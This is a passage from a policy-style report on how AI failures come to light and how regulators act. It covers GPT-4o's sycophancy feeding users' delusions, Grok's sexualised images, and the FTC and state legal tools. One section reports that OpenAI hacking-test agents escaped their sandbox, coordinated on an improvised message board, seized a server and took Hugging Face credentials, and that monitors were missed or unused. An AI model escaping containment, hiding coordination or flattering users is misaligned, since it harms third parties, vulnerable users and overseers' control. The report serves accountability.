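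OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why testing hadn't stopped the release. None of OpenAI's pre-deployment tests measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, although its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. The tests OpenAI did run had good results, as did the trial with users. But OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, which probably rewarded agreeable answers. The trial measured whether users liked the answers, so a flattering model was likely to pass. Only expert testers had raised concerns, and OpenAI gave more weight to the test and trial results.

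Withdrawing the update didn't solve the more serious problem. The Utah mother complained in March, and two other people told the FTC about disturbing conversations between 3 and 11 April, so the update, released at the end of April, can't have caused any of those complaints. The late-March version that OpenAI restored also had problems. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, which included the restored version. The complaints Gizmodo obtained show that people were still reporting delusions to the FTC in July. Public mockery had led OpenAI to withdraw the most irritating version within days, but the version it restored remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

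OpenAI had received its own warning about delusions in March, when Altman and other leaders got a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked staff to look into it. The senders were delighted, so they would probably never have contacted a complaint hotline, though their families might have.

OpenAI still didn't know how many people were affected. Its investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not for users in distress. On 2 May, the company wrote that sycophancy could raise mental health concerns. In August, after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company, it acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published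 on 27 October, provided figures. The last column below applies its percentages to the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had around that time.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indications of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (including implicit signs) | 1.2 million |
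| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, and the figures don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill.

Because the signs are so rare, small detection errors can greatly change the estimates. Suppose 700 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and OpenAI's software finds all of them but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users. It would flag about 1,700 people, more than half of them by mistake, and produce an estimate of 0.17% instead of 0.07%. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to find enough of the real cases, and that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

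Even so, OpenAI's figures are on a different scale from anything outsiders had collected. WIRED's 32 months of FTC complaints included only seven about delusions or similar crises. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Those cases showed how bad the outcomes could be, but estimating how many users might be at risk required OpenAI's logs. OpenAI published an estimate at least seven months after the emails to Altman.

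It is hard to say when OpenAI corrected the fault. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. In OpenAI's own tests on conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the August version of GPT-5 followed the company's guidelines only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for the October version. OpenAI chose those conversations because models tend to fail on them, so the failure rate in ordinary use would have been much lower. But the results suggest that the August release left much to fix.

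### Grok's sexualised images

On 29 December 2025, the social network X began letting users alter real photographs with Grok, the chatbot made by its sister company xAI, according to Newswav. People used the feature to undress women and children in pictures. Grok posted many of the results publicly on X, so outsiders could see the fault and count examples without xAI's help.

AI Forensics, a research group, was among the first to notice the problem with Grok's images. It studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that more than half of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those showed women. The study period began four days before the new feature launched, so the problem may have started before the launch.

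Regulators moved within days:

- On 5 January Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X. It gave the company until 9 January to explain itself, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026).
- On 7 January Britain's privacy regulator announced that it had contacted X and xAI after receiving complaints, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).
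- On 9 January X limited the feature to paying users.
- On 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation.
- On 14 January xAI announced restrictions on image editing for all users, as reported in Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026).

Governments in India, Malaysia and the United States also opened investigations, and Ireland's online safety regulator raised the matter with the European Commission. The privacy regulator's announcement is the clearest evidence that complaints to an official body mattered. Ofcom referred only to "reports", which could have come from victims, journalists or researchers.

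X at first treated the images as misconduct by users. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Probed by UK Over Grok's Thousands of Sexualized Images* (2026) notes that the company said it removed illegal content and suspended accounts. Those steps did not stop Grok from undressing strangers in images for other users. X addressed the tool itself with its January 14 changes, saying it would block Grok from making images of real people in bikinis or underwear where such images are illegal. The next morning, however, users in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still make pictures of real people in swimwear. Ofcom welcomed the changes but continued its investigation.

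The best-known figures came later, on 22 January, when The New York Times (2026) estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. It also reported the Center for Countering Digital Hate's broader estimate of just over three million sexualised images of men, women and children. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the center used AI to help classify a sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million, and judged 12,995 of the sample sexualised.

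A sample that large gives a fairly precise total, but the definition was broad. It included people in swimwear or underwear, so an adult who asked Grok for a beach picture of themselves could add to the count. The estimate of about 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise because it rests on roughly 100 images in the sample, though even 100 would be a serious failure. The center found that 29% of those images were still accessible on X on 15 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

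Outsiders documented the harm first, but they didn't have to tell xAI that Grok could make such pictures. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* recounts that Elon Musk, who runs the company, had reposted generated images of himself and Bill Gates in bikinis. Musk later appeared to blame "adversarial hacking", according to Newswav. Outsiders added evidence that people were using the tool on children and on adults who had not agreed to it. No internal document made public appears to show when xAI's staff learned about the images of children.

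### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, to look for solutions to the test. Consumer agencies had nothing to detect, because no consumer had used the agents or lost money to them. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so this is at most a borderline failure of a deployed system.

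Hugging Face noticed the break-in itself. Its monitoring software uses a language model to sort security alerts, and several alerts together revealed the intrusion, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the company cut off the agents' access on 13 July, about two days after they entered its production systems. By 16 July the company had told law enforcement and the public. It knew that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not whose system it was. It incorrectly suggested that the attacker had used either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open model with none.

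Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own computers, and reconstructed more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. Other external detectors, such as a bank or agency using a commercial model to study criminals' prompts, could have the same problem.

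OpenAI had been missing warnings for weeks. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to the hacking test but let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights both episodes. After another alert on 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal software server. Staff repaired the server, and hacking tests resumed two days later. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling that incident had not grasped the importance of the message board.

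On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI asked the company, as a worried customer, whether its data had been affected. OpenAI had not yet connected the attack with its own agents. An internal alert on 19 July started a new investigation, and the next day staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

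Hugging Face detected the break-in, and the two companies identified its source by comparing records. Shared credentials made the connection, as a shared account number did for IC3 in the Missouri and Oregon frauds. Hugging Face might eventually have identified OpenAI from the server name alone, but OpenAI could have prevented the attack by acting on what it saw in May or June. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It had not been using the automatic reviewer from its commercial products in these tests. When it later ran that reviewer on records of the incident, the reviewer flagged many of the dangerous actions.

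### When the developer already knew

OpenAI made its public statement eight weeks after its first internal observations, a gap that the five-day lead time for Hugging Face doesn't show. For most of that time OpenAI knew that agents were getting around their restrictions, and on 6 July it privately reported one of the security flaws to the software's maker. It was slow to understand and disclose the escape, but it announced its role in the attack on 21 July, a day after finding evidence that linked the agents to the break-in.

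"The developer knew" can also mean that one team knew and the people making decisions did not, as with the message board. But with the flattering GPT-4o update, the testers' doubts did reach the people deciding on the release, who overruled them. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI had flagged the attacker's conversations eight months before the shooting. More complaints from outsiders wouldn't have given OpenAI much new information in either of the OpenAI cases, though they might have put more pressure on it to act.

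OpenAI's staff had studied the broader danger of emotional dependence years earlier. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher there, became worried about vulnerable people who used Replika, a companion app then built on OpenAI's technology. Krueger tested the underlying model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger told The New York Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." This shows that OpenAI knew about a type of risk, but not that anyone there knew in early 2025 that a particular version of ChatGPT was feeding delusions.

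Court filings also need careful reading. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI and Altman knew about ChatGPT's dangers and ignored them. Some of its strongest evidence that they knew is a 2023 technical report in which OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 might give advice on committing crimes. But OpenAI published that report, so it is also evidence that the company disclosed the danger.

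Florida also alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into one week to launch before a Google model, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. If true, this would help explain why OpenAI missed faults in GPT-4o. However, the allegation concerns the original launch in May 2024, not the update withdrawn nearly a year later. This part of the complaint is also based mostly on press reports rather than internal documents. According to OpenAI's own account and interviews with its employees, which are still the best evidence about the update, testers raised doubts before its release.

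### What outsiders catch and what they miss

Outsiders did best when the fault was easy to see. Anyone could see Grok's pictures, and millions of people could compare ChatGPT's flattery with how it had behaved a week earlier. Repetition also helped, because thousands of similar strange answers could not be a fluke. People are also more likely to speak up when a fault harms them in a way they can recognise, such as by losing them money or humiliating them.

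Consumer protection agencies and fraud-reporting services do much worse at detecting faults that are rare or that the victim can't recognise. A user who believes that ChatGPT has revealed the secrets of the universe has no reason to complain, and a child may see nothing wrong with a talking toy bear's advice. Relatives and testers can catch some of these faults, but they can do little to detect failures inside a company, which may leave no outside trace until the damage is done. The public learned from Anthropic and Meta themselves, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release.

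Developers also miss problems, largely because they are not looking for them. In early 2025, OpenAI had investigators searching for fraud but nobody searching for psychological distress, although the evidence of both was in the same logs. AI companies have since published several accounts of scammers they caught, but they do not always find the scams themselves. OpenAI's investigation of the Cambodian network began with a lead from WhatsApp.

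### Why famous cases are a biased sample

A count of the cases in the table would exaggerate how often outsiders notice a failure first, because faults that outsiders find are much more likely to make the news. For example, OpenAI rejected most of the candidates for its April 2025 update before release, and any faults its tests found in them never became public cases.

Suppose developers are first to find 80 of 100 faults and outsiders the other 20. If the public hears about 15 of the outsiders' discoveries but only four of the developers', outsiders will appear to have been first in 15 of 19 known cases, or 79%, when the true figure is 20%. The bias can also favor developers. The list of known cases omits harms that neither side has noticed and cases in which a developer ignored a customer's complaint and later presented the fault as its own discovery.

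A fairer test would start with a developer's complete internal list of confirmed faults, including those it fixed quietly. An independent reviewer would then search the company's records, its support inbox and the complaint databases for the earliest sign of each fault. The Microsoft study of cloud incidents came close, because it began with internal incident records instead of news stories. No developer appears to have published a comparable study of harm to consumers.

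## Legal powers to obtain company records and force changes

California's attorney general opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena. In 2026 OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to the state's lawsuit, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Complaint databases and outside testers could not have produced the larger number.

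An agency can often demand a company's records before proving any wrongdoing, but to force a change it generally has to show that the company broke the law or persuade it to settle. Most American cases against AI companies rely on general bans on unfair and deceptive practices, which long predate chatbots.

### The tests for unfairness and deception

Under federal law, a business practice is unfair if it meets all of these conditions:

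- It causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
- Consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

The words "or is likely to" make the test suitable for early detection. If a wellness app's chatbot tells people to stop taking lithium, the FTC can act before any of them is hospitalized. But the FTC has long held that emotional distress alone will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. That would weaken a case based on complaints like that of the Florida user who felt manipulated by ChatGPT's simulated intimacy.

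The app's maker would probably argue that the man on lithium could have avoided the injury by asking his doctor. The FTC could reply that he had no way to tell this answer from the app's good ones. The company would also want to count all the help the chatbot had given people as a benefit, while the FTC would count only what anyone gained from the lack of a safeguard against advice to stop medication. The FTC's way of counting makes more sense if the company could add the safeguard at little cost and keep nearly all the app's benefits.

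A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent or injury. If the wellness app advertised its advice as "clinically safe", the advertisement and a few dozen test conversations might be enough to prove deception. An unfairness case would usually need far more of the company's records, which may help explain why the FTC's AI cases have mostly been about advertising.

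State tests can be broader. The Florida Attorney General relies on one that treats a practice as unfair if it offends public policy and is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers". The state still closely follows the federal test in its complaint, repeatedly alleging that ChatGPT's harms are substantial, outweigh its benefits and cannot reasonably be avoided.

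### From complaints to company files

The FTC's main tools differ in what they can achieve and how quickly.

| Tool | What it does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Market study under section 6(b) of the FTC Act | Makes companies answer written questions, even if the FTC suspects no violation | Findings can take years |
| Civil investigative demand | Compels documents, written answers and testimony | If a company refuses, the FTC must go to court |
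| Order | Requires or bans specific conduct, often for 20 years | Requires a settlement or a successful case |
| Civil penalty | Costs a company up to $53,088 per violation, at the 2025 rate | Generally unavailable for a first unfair or deceptive practice that breaks no specific rule |

Suppose a dozen people complain to the FTC about the wellness app, and FTC staff get the same bad advice when they test it. The commissioners can authorise an investigation and send the company a civil investigative demand, an order similar to a subpoena. The FTC could ask which model the app uses, which versions it has run, what the company's own tests found, and what the chatbot told users who mentioned lithium. The answers would identify the model's developer, and the FTC could then send it a demand too. This would solve the attribution problem that the doctors in the bromide case could not.

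An agency can also demand the complaints that customers sent to the company's support staff, which matters because fraud victims complain to sellers at least ten times as often as to government bodies. In 2023, for example, the FTC sent OpenAI a 20-page demand that asked, among many other things, about complaints that its products had made false or harmful statements about people. No outcome of that investigation appears to be public.

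A company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw a demand for records, and the two sides often negotiate over what the company must produce. Evidence can be lost in the meantime, so investigators need to tell the company early to preserve relevant logs. OpenAI, for example, normally erases a conversation within 30 days after the user deletes it.

The FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid shows what an order can do about an AI failure. The FTC alleged that the chain's facial recognition system produced thousands of false matches between 2012 and 2020, leading staff to follow or search innocent customers, and that Rite Aid failed to test the system's accuracy or track its errors. A settlement in December 2023 barred the chain from using facial recognition for security for five years and made it delete the images and the algorithms built from them. If Rite Aid later used a similar system,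 it would have to investigate complaints from the people affected and answer them in writing. The settlement came more than three years after Rite Aid had stopped using the technology.

### The study of companion chatbots

On September 11, 2025, the FTC used section 6(b) to question seven companies about chatbots that act as companions. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC was mainly concerned about children and teenagers. It asked how the companies test for harm before and after release, make money from user engagement, enforce age limits, and handle the personal information in conversations.

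Consumer groups had asked the FTC that June to investigate chatbots that pose as therapists, and parents had sued Character Technologies and OpenAI. The FTC did not say whether the request, the lawsuits or any individual complaint had prompted the study.

Mengesha and colleagues had to apply OpenAI's figures to every other company when they estimated how often chatbots respond badly to suicidal users. The FTC can ask all seven companies the same question and compare their answers, including those from companies that have never published such figures.

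But the FTC does not appear to have published any findings in the nearly 15 months since. Its earlier studies suggest this is not unusual. A study of AI companies' partnerships with cloud providers took about a year, and one of social media and video services took almost four. After that long, findings about a chatbot could describe a model that nobody uses any more. The FTC could reduce the delay by publishing basic figures, such as how many conversations each company flags for self-harm, before the full analysis.

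### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The investigation that the FTC confirmed on September 30, 2026 goes further, because the agency is looking for violations of the law. It's unclear what started it. According to Constantin's *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (2026), an FTC spokesperson said it began in the summer. A senior official told the New York Post that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson had opened it "a few weeks ago", but also that he had opened it before the Hugging Face break-in, which was 11 weeks earlier. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* reports only that Ferguson had concerns before the break-in and that the matter became more urgent after it. None of the officials quoted said that consumer complaints had prompted the investigation.

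The FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14. A source quoted in *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) said each demand is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC also plans to make top executives testify. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands to CBS News but declined further comment.

The request for marketing material suggests that the FTC is considering a deception case, in which it would compare what the companies told the public about safety with what their staff knew. The case would depend partly on whether the claims were material, meaning likely to affect consumers' choices. A claim that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers obviously affects parents' choices, but a claim about how a company isolates experimental models is less obviously important to someone choosing a chatbot.

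An unfairness case over the Hugging Face break-in would require substantial injury to consumers, and the known injury is fairly small. The agents accessed five customer datasets, according to a Hugging Face statement reported by Xinhua. The FTC could argue that the testing was likely to cause much greater injury. It has taken action against companies that failed to reasonably protect consumers' data, though those companies were usually the victims of an intrusion rather than its source.

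The public doesn't know what the demands ask about conversations with ordinary users. If they focus on escaped agents, the FTC could get thousands of documents without learning anything about bad medical advice or delusions, which are closer to the complaints it has received.

### Demands on independent evaluators

The FTC also plans to seek information and testimony from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic have used METR to investigate incidents involving their agents, according to the Milwaukee Sun. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) describes METR as one of the organisations under investigation. It seems more likely that the FTC wants METR as a witness, because the agency's consumer protection powers mostly don't extend to genuine nonprofits, but it can demand evidence from almost anyone. Curi later reported that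 demands to third-party AI organisations would follow, but didn't name any.

METR's records could be valuable because an evaluator's notes may show what a developer's staff said about an incident at the time, before lawyers and public relations staff had prepared an account of it. The FTC could compare those notes with the developer's documents to see if anything was missing.

If the FTC demands records from evaluators, developers may give evaluators less access in future. A confidentiality agreement is generally no defence against a lawful demand, so a developer that lets an evaluator read its logs would have to assume that the FTC might see the evaluator's notes. The developer might insist that evaluators work only on its computers and take nothing away. Evaluators might also write less down. Answering a long demand could take a small nonprofit months of work and lead to large legal fees.

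An agency could also use a demand to punish a critic. In 2025 the FTC demanded documents from Media Matters, a group that monitors conservative media. A federal judge blocked the demand that August, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting, and the FTC appealed. There is no sign of a similar motive in METR's case, but other evaluators will have noticed what happened to Media Matters.

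Some of these problems seem avoidable. The FTC could ask the developer for its documents first, then ask the evaluator only for what is missing. Evaluators could state in their contracts that they will comply with lawful demands, so that nobody is surprised. Congress could give evaluators some of the protection that banks have when they report suspicious activity, although the case for this protection depends on how broadly the FTC uses its powers.

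### What prompted the state cases

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026, for unfair and deceptive practices and for creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community. The state's 141 paragraphs of factual allegations cite news stories, studies and private lawsuits, but no consumer complaints made to the state. For example, the Attorney General alleges that a Texas teenager, Sam Nelson, died after ChatGPT told him it was safe to combine the supplement kratom with Xanax. This allegation cites an article about his parents' lawsuit.

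Florida may have had complaints that it chose not to cite. But court filings by families are often better evidence than complaints. The state could quote ChatGPT's replies to Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, because his parents' lawyers had already quoted them. A lawyer who takes a case like the Utah mother's will immediately ask for the conversation, but nobody seems to have asked for it when she complained to the FTC.

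On September 28 Florida asked a court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. Its new evidence again came from journalists, in an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of potential security incidents (Walker, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, 2026). Eight states filed another suit against OpenAI on October 14, accusing it of misleading users, including children, about its chatbot's safety (Stanciuc, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, 2026).

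California's suit, filed on November 16, arose from the Hugging Face break-in. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The opening summary of the case doesn't mention any complaints from consumers, which is unsurprising because the case concerns internal tests.

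California's complaint says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. But in OpenAI's published account, an internal alert led staff to discover it, though only after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

The case also shows how a company can resist subpoenas. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI responded to the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If that is accurate, the state learned how many times OpenAI had lost control but not what happened each time. A count can justify a lawsuit, but engineers at other companies would need the details to find the same weakness in their own systems.

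California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from the alleged violations and pay $2,500 per violation for each of the two main defendants. The total depends on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents counted once against each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If each misleading statement shown to each of a million Californians counted, the penalty would be billions of dollars. Courts have some discretion over how to count violations. In an earlier case about pelvic mesh implants, California's courts counted individual misleading communications, and Johnson & Johnson's penalties came to $302 million.

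A private lawsuit also led to state action against Character.AI, an app where users talk to chatbots that play characters. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that several states began investigating after a 2024 suit alleged that the app's chatbots had contributed to a child's suicide. The investigation found potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law. The company has since gone into bankruptcy, and on October 14, 2026 a bipartisan coalition of 40 attorneys general asked for protections in any sale of its business or data. It is unclear from the announcement whether complaints to the states also helped prompt their action.

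The company holds private conversations about users' mental health and relationships, including children's. The coalition worries that a buyer could misuse them or reverse the limits Character.AI voluntarily placed on minors. A buyer might also delete the logs, which may be the best record of how companion chatbots affect children. A court that wants to protect users' privacy should therefore be careful not to order their destruction before investigators have finished with them.

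Pennsylvania took a different approach to the same company. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) describes the state's action as a leading example of states pursuing AI products that present themselves as substitutes for licensed professionals. Outside detectors are well suited to such cases because a tester can show in one conversation that a chatbot claims to be a licensed doctor, and nobody has to prove that it made a patient worse.

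In the state cases whose origins are public, agencies acted on lawsuits, news reports and the developer's own disclosures. These are the most prominent cases, and consumer complaints may matter more in small ones that nobody writes about. Complaints may also have influenced which companies the states were watching. But there is little public evidence so far that a cluster of complaints has led an American agency to investigate a fault in a chatbot.

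### Super-complaints and European enforcement

British law allows designated groups, such as Which? and Citizens Advice, to make a "super-complaint" to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) if they believe a feature of a market is significantly harming consumers. The CMA must publish a response within 90 days, explaining what action it will take, if any, and why.

The table compares this with other ways to alert the authorities.

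| Route | Who can use it | What the authority must do |
|---|---|---|
| Report to the FTC | Anyone | Nothing specific |
| British super-complaint | Designated consumer groups | Publish a response with reasons within 90 days |
| Alert to the EU's consumer enforcement network | Consumer groups and other bodies given this power | Nothing specific |
| Complaint under the EU AI Act | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act | Take it into account when monitoring the market |

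A super-complaint would suit a fault shared by many small products, such as wellness apps that run on the same model. A consumer group could test them all and file one complaint about the whole market.

The best precedent is the super-complaint that Which? made to the Payment Systems Regulator in September 2016 about fraud victims tricked into sending bank transfers. The regulator, which has a similar duty to respond by a deadline, replied that December. It agreed that banks should do more but declined to make them liable for the losses. A voluntary code followed in 2019, but the mandatory reimbursement rule did not take effect until eight years after the super-complaint.

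Since April 2025 the CMA has also been able to decide, without going to court, that a company has broken consumer law. It can order changes and refunds, and fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. This gives it much stronger powers than the FTC, which generally can't fine a company for a first offence. The CMA's first cases under these powers, opened in November 2025, were about pricing and sales tactics.

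British consumer law might not cover the lithium case, however. Much of it concerns practices that affect a consumer's decisions about a transaction, such as whether to buy or keep a product. That clearly includes falsely claiming that an app is safe, but probably not giving bad advice that leads someone to stop taking a medicine.

EU consumer law has a similar focus, and national authorities enforce it. When a practice affects several countries, the authorities can investigate together through their enforcement network, and maximum fines must be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned. The authorities can also buy products undercover, as PIRG did with toys. In June 2025, Italy's competition authority used ordinary consumer law to open a case against the Chinese company DeepSeek for not warning users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent facts. The authority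 closed the case after DeepSeek promised better warnings.

The AI Act also lets market surveillance authorities, which check products against EU rules, obtain technical documents and training data for high-risk systems, and sometimes the source code. The AI Office can demand documents from makers of general-purpose models and test the models itself. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine those companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

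Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority, but only about a breach of the Act. The sister of the man on lithium might struggle to identify one, because if the wellness app isn't a high-risk system, even dangerous advice may not break any of the Act's rules. The Act also doesn't guarantee her a decision on her complaint.

### Late action and small staffs

Most of these powers work slowly. Investigators collect documents, companies object, and a court case can take years. Courts can issue temporary injunctions, as Florida has requested, but a judge will want strong evidence before restricting a product that hundreds of millions of people use. An agency that spots a fault early is therefore more likely to get it fixed quickly if it also tells the developer. The FTC, for example, doesn't need to win a case before sending OpenAI a list of prompts that produce dangerous answers.

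Agencies also have too few people to interpret the records they receive. Ferguson told Congress in 2025 that he planned to cut the FTC's staff to about 1,100. Those employees cover mergers and every kind of consumer fraud as well as AI, and only a small number are technologists. A developer could comply fully with a 50-page demand by handing over millions of documents, leaving the FTC to work out which ones matter. The CFPB, which handles complaints about banks' chatbots, has also lost much of its capacity.

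A company usually has to show the FTC its confidential records, including trade secrets, but the FTC is not allowed to publish them. If a case ends in a settlement, the public may see only a short complaint and an order. The test results and internal messages stay in the FTC's files, so other developers may never learn which safeguard failed.

### Political direction and federal override

The FTC's priorities can change with the president's. In 2024 it acted against Rytr, an AI writing service, because people could use it to produce fake reviews. Voice-cloning scams raise a similar question about when a toolmaker is responsible for what its customers do. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, citing the administration's AI policy. A company that makes a voice-cloning tool could reasonably conclude that the FTC had become less likely to act against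 it.

President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. Ferguson also co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, which has told AI companies to report incidents immediately and fix them. It is hard to say whether the president's influence makes the FTC more or less likely to act against AI companies. Trump has repeatedly called fears about AI a hoax, according to the Milwaukee Sun, and Walker reports that Ferguson has accused AI companies of spreading panic to win a regulatory "moat" against smaller rivals. Yet Ferguson opened the investigation, and the FTC confirmed it a day after the White House hosted AI companies to sign a voluntary safety accord.

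State attorneys general are a useful check because they don't answer to the president, and attorneys general from both parties have brought cases. The federal government has tried to limit what states can do about AI. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state rules that make AI models alter "truthful outputs".

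An executive order can't cancel a state law on its own. That takes a court or Congress, and Congress does not appear to have passed a general override since. The consumer laws behind these suits also apply to car dealers and payday lenders as much as to OpenAI, so exempting AI companies from them would be much harder to defend than overriding a patchwork of new AI laws. For now, the override campaign seems a bigger threat to state laws on reporting AI incidents than to state lawsuits.

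### What the companies say

OpenAI's main public objection to California's suit is that it singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. A spokesperson said that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The objection has some force, because if agencies mostly sue companies that disclose their incidents, other companies will learn to disclose less. But OpenAI disclosed only 27 of more than 80 incidents, and California's case is partly about what it left out. Agencies could encourage openness by treating prompt and complete disclosure as a reason for lower penalties.

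Companies can also object that "unfair" is too vague to guide engineers, who can't know in advance how many bad answers a court will tolerate. Anthropic warned investors that AI agents create significant and unpredictable legal risks. Ferguson replies that the United States should look to existing laws before it writes new ones. He has also suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack someone. General standards have one clear advantage for early detection, which is that they can cover faults no legislator has thought of.

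Another defence is that a chatbot's answers are speech, which the US Constitution protects. Character Technologies made this argument in the wrongful death case that prompted the state investigations. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept it at that stage and let most of the case continue. Higher courts have not settled the question. A ruling for the companies would make it much harder to order changes to what a chatbot tells people, but it would matter less in cases about false advertising, which gets little constitutional protection.

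Finally, companies argue that handing over logs would violate their users' privacy. OpenAI made this argument in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, but the court ordered it to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, under rules that limit who can see them. Investigators of AI failures could ask for a similar sample. A fault that affected one conversation in 100,000 should appear about 200 times in a sample of that size, far more than the FTC is likely to learn about from complaints.

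## Laws that require AI incidents to be reported

An agency has to suspect that something went wrong before it can demand a company's logs. Reporting laws instead require the company to tell the government about a serious failure within days of learning of it. The EU, California and New York have passed such laws for AI since 2024, but few of the harms that people report to consumer agencies meet the laws' definitions of a reportable incident.

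### Who must report, and how quickly

| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline | In effect in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | National market surveillance authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | On paper |
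| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents and possible corrections | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes |
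| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | The same as California | A new state office | 72 hours | No, due in January 2027 |

In EU law, a "provider" is a company that puts a system or model on the market under its own name. In the lithium case, the wellness app's maker is the provider of the system, and the model's developer is the provider of the model. High-risk systems include those used for credit scoring or recruitment, and safety components of some regulated products. Models with systemic risk are broadly the most capable ones.

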